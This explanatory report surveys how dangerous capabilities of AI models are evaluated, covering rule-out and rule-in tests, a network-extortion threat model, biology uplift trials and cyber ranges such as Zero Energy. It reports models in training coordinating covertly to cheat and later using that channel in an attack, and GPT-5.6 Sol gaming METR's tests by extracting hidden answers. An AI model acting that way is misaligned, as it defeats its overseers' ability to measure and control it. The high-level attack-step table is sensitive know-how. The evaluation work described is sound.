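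One test can rarely do both jobs. A good rule-out test has to be easy enough that almost any dangerous model would pass, which means that many harmless ones pass too. A good rule-in test has to be hard enough that harmless models fail, and some dangerous ones will fail with them. Imagine that 98% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass the rule-out test, while 50% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones pass the rule-in test. For a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing, Bayes' rule gives:

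| Result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---:|
| Fails the rule-out test | 1% |
| Passes the rule-out test | 29% |
| Fails the rule-in test | 11% |
| Passes the rule-in test | 93% |
| Passes the rule-out test but fails the rule-in test | 17% |

A battery needs both kinds of test because failing the rule-out test is much more reassuring than failing the rule-in test, while passing the rule-in test is much stronger evidence of danger than passing the rule-out test. The developer learns almost nothing from the results in the last row, which assumes that the two tests' errors are independent.

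OpenAI was in a similar position with Astra. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical abilities in the unreleased model. OpenAI ran further tests, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

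Ruling out a dangerous capability gets harder as models improve. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. By February 2026, the company was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and its assessments had become more subjective than it wanted (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its operators' work.

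David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang quotes him to support the case for better attacker profiles. Krueger's claim is too strong for a model that clearly fails at something the harm requires, but it does apply to a model that passes every rule-out test, as more of the newest models now do.

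### A worked example: network extortion

Suppose four people want to break into the networks of medium-sized companies, lock their data and demand payment. One of them can adapt existing attack tools but cannot find new software flaws. The group has $10,000, rented servers and three months, and knows nobody who would do the harder work for it. Zhang cites a scale of attackers from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The group is slightly stronger than that scale's "professional opportunistic" attacker, who is one person with security skills, a few weeks and up to $10,000.

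A single attack would not be a catastrophe. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If each attack cost its victim $10 million, causing $200 billion of damage would take 20,000 attacks. The tester therefore has to find out whether the model lets the group do something it cannot do now, and how much human work each attack would still take.

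| Step | What the group can do now | What the model might add | Candidate test | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a victim | Research a few companies a week | Research hundreds at once | Rank fictional companies by how exposed they are | The group saves time but gains no new ability | Little reassurance: the group can do this itself |
| Get into one computer | Deceive staff or buy stolen passwords, with some success | More convincing messages, faster use of known flaws | Enter a practice machine that has a known flaw | The group may get in more often | Little reassurance: the group can buy access |
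| Take control of the network (the bottleneck) | Usually gets no further than the first computer | Find a route to the important machines | Start from one ordinary account in a practice network and gain control of it | The bottleneck may be gone, so the whole operation needs testing | Strong evidence against danger from this group |
| Lock the data | Use bought software, which often misses the backups | Adapt the attack to the victim's systems | Locate the backups in a practice network | Victims may find it harder to recover | Some victims can recover without paying |
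| Collect payment | Negotiate with one victim at a time | Negotiate with many, in any language | Negotiate with volunteers in a simulation | The group can handle more victims | Little reassurance: the group can do this itself |
| Repeat the whole operation | Cannot do it | Carry out most steps with little supervision | Complete the operation in several defended practice networks while testers record the human hours | Real danger, possibly on a large scale | The model may still help a group that does some steps itself |

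Only the network-control test can rule out the danger from this group, because the group can already manage or partly buy each of the other single steps. Even that result is reliable only if testers brought out the model's best performance. The result would also mean little for a state intelligence agency, which can already take control of networks, so a different actor needs a separate table.

The whole-operation test is the rule-in test, and what we can conclude from a failure depends on how hard the test is. Stelling and colleagues quote a similar scenario from Meta's framework, in which a model has to break into a company network protected by the best current practices, for a purpose such as ransom. A model that fails there might still help the group attack a company that hasn't kept its software up to date.

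The table leaves out defenders, who may have the same model. CSIS reports that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced patches for 11. After the July attack, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. Such tools could limit the harm the group does, but they protect only the companies that use them.

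### Which risks developers track

A developer cannot make such a table for every conceivable harm. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm would reach the scale given above.
- *Net new*: the actor could not achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
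- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

Three areas met all five in the 2025 framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI researches others without tracking them as closely, including nuclear weapons, deliberate underperformance on tests, and the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. The July attack on Hugging Face came close to the last. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

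For each of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, Google defines a "critical capability level", the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. This definition suits rule-out tests, since a model that clearly lacks one of those abilities is below the level. Google covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment. In April 2026, it added lower levels for risks that are significant but not severe.

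Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of AI research. In May 2026, it revised the threshold for novel weapons to match its threat model more closely. Zhang found no description of a cyber attacker in the April 2026 version, although Anthropic had withheld a model from general release that month because of the model's hacking ability. Since February 2026, the company has also published reports that assess the risk from all its deployed models together, which can cover dangers that have no threshold.

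The developers disagree most clearly about persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Google still tracks manipulation. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replies that OpenAI remains responsible even if society needs to act, and notes that the framework's previous version had a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. Stelling and colleagues observe that OpenAI does not explain which criteria the excluded risks fail to meet.

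The requirement that a risk be measurable is the most questionable of the five. It keeps a battery from filling up with meaningless tests, but a serious risk can be hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons off its main list partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information, although it expects nuclear harm to be more severe than radiological harm. Cohere excludes nuclear risks and self-replication because research on them is immature. Neither reason shows that the danger is small. A developer that cannot yet test for a danger can still restrict access or block the relevant requests, as OpenAI does for nuclear weapons.

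### Paths nobody has listed

A battery built from threat models covers only the harms its designers thought of. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks on whether they committed the developer to a process for finding new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. Developers may do more in practice than they promise in these documents. In its 2026 framework, Google commits to keep looking for further risk areas but describes no specific method for finding them.

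The list does not have to be complete to be useful, because different harms often require the same ability. For example, the ability to find unknown software flaws would help an extortionist, a spy and a model trying to escape from its test environment. Testing for that ability gives some warning even about plans nobody has described. However, when a model fails a rule-out test, the result is evidence only against paths that need the tested ability, and an unlisted path might not need it.

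Open-ended red-teaming lets experts with access to the model look for dangers without a fixed set of tasks. It has been useful in at least one case, when the outside expert exploring what GPT-4 could do gave it tools for finding and ordering chemicals. By 2025, OpenAI's routine biological tests covered ordering materials over the internet. But the experts still have to think of the danger, and Zhang notes that results depend heavily on who takes part and what resources they have. One team might therefore miss a danger that another would find.

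Automated discovery replaces some of the experts with a model that invents tasks. A second model attempts them, and a grader picks out successes that the developers did not expect. This method can cover thousands of tasks, but a long list of successes would show only that the search is broad. A developer could test whether the search detects dangerous abilities by training a model to have a hidden ability and checking whether the search finds it. The grader is a weak point because it has to recognise success at tasks that nobody can safely carry out in full.

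Developers can also watch for surprising jumps between versions. After each round of post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, Google compares the new version's size, origin and general benchmark scores with those of the last version it fully assessed. It may also run quick versions of its risk tests. General scores can miss a narrow new skill, so a developer would do better to track many skills separately and compare each with its past trend. This produces false alarms. With 200 skills and normally distributed noise, about five per version would exceed their trend by more than two standard deviations by chance. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would reduce this to about one false alarm in every four versions, but would miss smaller real jumps.

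Astra is the best evidence that watching for jumps in ability can work. OpenAI noticed the model's advance in hacking within days, before release, and paused some of the related work. But OpenAI was already testing for hacking, so the case provides little evidence that a developer would notice a jump in an ability nobody was testing for.

According to a timeline cited by CSIS, before the Hugging Face attack, models in training had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI discovered the coordination only because it caused an outage. The company fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

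## Question sets and trials with people: the case of biology

Testers have tried the widest range of tests in biology, where they ask whether a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The answer depends heavily on the form of the test. Models now answer questions about failed virology experiments better than virologists do. But in the largest public laboratory trial, beginners with models were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with only the internet. Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest of these tests and the furthest from real work, while laboratory trials take months.

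### Multiple-choice questions

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 questions with four options each, and 1,273 of them are about biology. The questions leave out the most hazardous facts and cover related ones, on the assumption that a model that knows the related facts probably knows the hazardous ones too. A computer can mark the test quickly, and anyone can repeat it on a new model. The score shows whether the model can recognise correct answers, and guessing earns 25% on average. It doesn't show whether the model would offer the same facts to a beginner who described a problem badly.

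LAB-Bench, published by the non-profit FutureHouse in 2024, is closer to a researcher's daily work. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as reading figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. One part, ProtocolQA, asks how to correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues point out that such tests cover factual knowledge and short tasks in tidy digital settings. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots.) The tests don't measure manual skill or whether a user would notice that something is wrong and ask about it.

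Real laboratory data are also messier than test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data from wet labs, where people handle biological samples. OpenAI created it because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may not show the failed experiments and conflicting observations that laboratory workers have to interpret.

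### Questions about failed experiments

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. A team from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and two universities made the test, as Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. They wrote questions that are hard to answer with a search engine and gave each expert only questions from their own specialism, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The test has 322 questions, and about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

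The expert average is low partly because of the format. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each correctly 80% of the time. If her errors are independent, she gets full marks on only 26% of such questions (0.8⁶). At 90% per statement, she would get 53%, so a modest improvement in judgement can double the score. Someone guessing would get less than 2%, so a good score is much harder to get by luck than on WMDP.

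Models quickly overtook the experts. GPT-4o beat 53% of the virologists and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 67%, according to AI Frontiers. The leading reasoning model of 2025 beat 94%. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, which Hindustan Times describes as level with teams of top virologists.

Two developers' VCT scores may not be comparable, because many of the questions need images and a developer may leave those out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full test instead of 322 and leaves out the 172 that require images, so Beam's score rests on 107 questions.

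A low score on the VCT would be good evidence that a model can't give expert advice on virology experiments. A high score is harder to interpret because, as Hong and colleagues note, experts wrote the questions in technical language. Each question gives the model the details that matter, but a beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details to report, or may not recognise that the cells are dying.

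### Writing a protocol

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. To write one, a model must plan a whole procedure, including steps that nobody has asked about. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, grades protocols on a ten-point scale. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would not work. Two models assign the scores, and the institute has checked the scale by having people carry out selected protocols in a laboratory. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

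The institute also ran a trial in which non-experts wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from genetic material, some using models and others using only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that people with models were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 34% of the model group would have done so. If the internet group's rate had been 40%, the model group's would have been 76%. The institute's report gives neither the success rates nor the number of participants, so the practical size of the effect is hard to judge. Even so, an interval that starts at 2.8 is strong evidence that models help people write feasible protocols. The trial did not test whether the participants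 could follow their own protocols.

### Novices at a computer

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already have. Measuring it requires at least two groups, one with the model and one without.

Early trials found little uplift. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model made the experts' answers 0.82 points more complete and the students' answers 0.41 points more complete. According to OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, these effects were too small to be statistically significant. A trial by RAND compared attack plans from 15 teams and found no significant difference either, as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) records in its survey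 of such studies. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for models, later ran a much longer study with SecureBio and got different results. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices and gave them problems from eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT and LAB-Bench. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, each worked either with models or without them, usually on a single task.

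Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy with models was between three and four times as high as without them. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to experts.

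The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Many participants apparently failed to get the best answer out of the models, or got it and did not trust it. A trial with beginners can therefore underestimate what a more skilful user would achieve.

The choice of baseline mattered too. In a long virology design task, both groups received the research paper describing the method. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which the researchers consider statistically similar. They suspect the paper removed most of the models' advantage because participants no longer had to find the method themselves. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants and some models refused to help.

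### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory trials are rare, and the first ones were very small. Anthropic ran one with eight people and found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with ten participants who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The five who used a model tended to do better than the five who did not, but ten people are too few for a firm conclusion.

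Hong and colleagues ran a far larger trial at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well the classifiers worked.

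The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a safe proxy that can't replicate by itself and that people generally consider simpler to build than influenza, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

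The preregistered main outcome was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) achieved this, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Other results were better for the models. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, though chance could still explain the gap (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided the work after the first task into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This suggests that models helped people get started and make progress, even though few reached the end.

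The models made mistakes mainly when helping people assemble DNA, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access to them never uploaded an image for them to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

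The trial was still easier than the real thing in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately instead of carrying one project from beginning to end.

### How little nine completions can exclude

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the central tasks, which is too few to show whether models help or hinder. The completion rate was 5.2% in the model group and 6.6% in the group without models, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. If three more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38.

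Five people in the internet group finished. Under the researchers' test, at least 13 people in the model group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That would be a success rate of 17%, more than two and a half times the internet group's.

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions, expecting success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

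After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This is useful evidence of a modest benefit, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would, because the researchers chose this one after seeing how few people had finished.

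In the trial, 73 of the 77 people with access to models did not complete the central tasks in eight weeks, so mid-2025 models clearly did not enable most novices to do this work alone. This is reassuring about a single randomly chosen beginner, but less so if thousands of people might try. A rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% would then produce many more successes, and a trial of this size could easily miss it.

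### Why the results are compatible

The three main trials measured different outcomes:

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts, number not given | A feasible written protocol | 4.7 times the odds | Comparison group |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Correct answers and computer work | Over 17% | About 5% |
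| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three completed laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

A large gain in written work can nearly disappear in the laboratory. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of having a correct protocol from 20% to 60%. With or without the model, a novice with a correct protocol has a 10% chance of carrying it out, and a novice without one always fails. A writing trial would find that the model multiplied the odds of producing a correct protocol by six. In a laboratory trial with 77 people in each group, the success rate would rise from 2% to 6%, or from about two completions to about five. The laboratory result would be inconclusive even though the model had exactly the same effect as in the writing trial, where the result would look alarming.

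Both novice studies gave participants models that were available in mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models doesn't explain the gap between their results. Newer models' VCT scores, at over 55%, look much more worrying than the laboratory result partly because nobody in the Active Site trial had access to those models.

The one real disagreement is over whether using a model more leads to better results. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. The institute's finding may partly reflect persistence, since people who keep trying also ask more questions. Its report gives no laboratory figures for a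 comparison group, so we can't tell how many novices would have succeeded without the model.

### Do question sets overstate the danger?

People who think so usually point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions don't convey. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions have been available for decades, but that biologists learn to carry them out through repeated failure under a mentor. Even moving liquid with a pipette depends on the angle, speed and temperature, and some students need more than 50 attempts. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a model that scores 60% on the VCT may add little to the danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

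Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. Active Site's results partly support them. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends heavily on practical skill, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA, where the models' factual errors did the most damage, was much harder than they expected.

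SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concludes that models often gave incorrect advice and that tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. If wrong advice was an important barrier, better models could remove it, and the paper also shows that the accuracy of models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. This is a good reason not to apply the trial's result to current models, but it doesn't show that novices would now succeed, since some might still fail with correct advice.

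Every slow trial will have the same timing problem. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, but its results appeared in February 2026, after several developers had released better models. Testers could reduce the delay by keeping the novices' questions and putting them to each new model, with experts marking the answers. This would take days instead of months, and the questions would still be as vague and error-prone as those of real beginners. But it would not show how a beginner would react to a better answer or what they would ask next.

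Equipment could also make manual skill less important. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. Someone with access to such a robot could avoid some of the work that novices fail at, though they would still need to prepare materials and deal with faults.

Other critics think the trials recruit the wrong people. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first. Experts can ask precise questions and spot bad answers, and they already have the manual skills. Novices are far more numerous, but results from undergraduates are weak evidence of how much a model would help a trained virologist. No published laboratory trial has yet measured uplift to experts.

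### How developers combine the evidence

Developers run question sets on most new models and use trials with people less often. When the results conflict, developers have generally acted on the more worrying one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. None of the companies had shown that novices could succeed in a laboratory.

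Anthropic relies on trials in which people plan and write but do no laboratory work. In its 2025 trial, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model, and those using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company tested 33 biologists at doctoral level. Those with models earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully viable. These results fit Anthropic's later judgement that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the experts needed for novel weapons.

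Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state weapons programme. Zhang quotes the company as writing that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

OpenAI has added tests that are harder to pass from memory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model can't have read them, but such a small set can give only a rough estimate of its ability. In another test, the research group Sequitur asked Astra to carry out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. Simulation allows a much longer task than a question set, but it removes many of the accidents that make real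 laboratory work difficult.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* is more explicit than most about the limits of its question sets. It places Beam among the highest-scoring models on practical virology knowledge, but states that the VCT doesn't measure the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

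## Short tasks and whole operations: testing agents

Testers can check more directly in computer security than in biology whether a model can carry out an operation from start to finish, because they can build their own network and let the model attack it. They test the model as an agent, which decides for itself how to use its tools over many steps. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

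### What a test of an agent needs

A question set needs little more than questions and an answer key. A test of an agent also needs:

- an *environment* for the agent to act on, such as a group of virtual computers;
- *tools*, such as a command line and hacking software;
- a *budget* that limits how long the agent can work, which testers usually count in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes);
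- *partial credit*, to show how far an unsuccessful agent got;
- a *human baseline*, usually the time an expert would need.

The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can determine whether it passes a test. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each short hacking task when it compares models over time, but up to 100 million for an attack on a whole network. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the lower limit, recent models would solve too many of the short tasks for AISI to estimate how long a task they can handle. The limit keeps models comparable over time but makes all of them look weaker than they are. A developer who wants to rule out a danger therefore needs results from tests with a much higher token limit.

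Human baselines are often rough. AISI timed experts on over a third of its short tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those. Models also do poorly on some tasks that people finish quickly, so human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task will be for a model.

### From puzzles to networks

The short tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles. The tester hides a string of letters and numbers, called the flag, in a practice system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve it. Each puzzle tests a specific skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Marking is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. No model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation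 of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts without any passwords and has to explore the network, steal login details, move from one computer to the next and finally copy data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring method that groups the steps into nine milestones, so an agent that stops halfway gets credit for the milestones it reached.

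Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Much of its advantage therefore came from the complete runs, which matter most to someone assessing danger, and average step counts don't show how often a model finishes.

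AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate either success rate precisely, but one complete run is enough to show that a model can do the task. The newer Mythos Preview also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were coming close to completing The Last Ones on average.

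Puzzles and ranges can rank models differently. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's results for two open-weight models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, but on the range The Last Ones it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. A tester with only the puzzle scores would have overestimated how well both models could carry out a long attack. But AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because they come from fewer scenarios.

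A failure on a range is also harder to explain than a failure on a puzzle. The model may lack a hacking skill, or it may lose track of its plan after several hours. On the Cooling Tower range, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI could not conclude from the failure that the model was bad at attacking such equipment. A tester can investigate by starting new runs just before the step where the model got stuck. If the model then succeeds, that step was probably not the obstacle.

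### A network with better defences

The Last Ones is easier to attack than many real networks. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI could therefore conclude only that Mythos Preview was able to attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research systems. Its defences include software that watches each computer for attacks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route that its designers put there for the agent to find. The agent had to obtain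 the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account in the research section. AISI gave it no other instructions about how to proceed.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an infrastructure problem cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

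Short challenges showed little of this jump because GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the maximum score. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, Sol scored 94% on challenges in attacking simulated networks and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. On finding and exploiting software flaws, Sol scored 85% and Astra scored 100%.

The Zero Energy result is less impressive than it first appears because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. The test therefore doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside. The comparison with Sol is probably still valid, provided that Sol had the same advantage. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

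Zero Energy also had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to the attack. AISI switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the network had no cloud services or real users. The lack of defenders may matter most, because a staffed network would test a model's ability to avoid detection. On Irregular's tests of this skill, called evasion, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

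Other omissions could make the result an underestimate. AISI didn't give the models a human helper, and it thinks a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve their performance. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. If the extortion group in the earlier example could use such a model without its safeguards, a test of network control would no longer be reassuring.

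### Time horizons and the scoring of cheating

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR records how long people take to complete software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model solves nearly all one-hour tasks, half of the four-hour tasks and almost no 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is about four hours. To find that point, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails to complete, and it began to run out of them in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's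 *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol added another difficulty, because the result depended on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark its work. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

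| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

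A few long tasks can produce such a spread. Suppose a model attempts the five longest tasks in a suite, solves one honestly, fails one and cheats on three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the tester excludes the cheating attempts, the rate is 50%, based on only two tasks. For a strong model, the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, so how the tester counts cheating can change the time horizon substantially.

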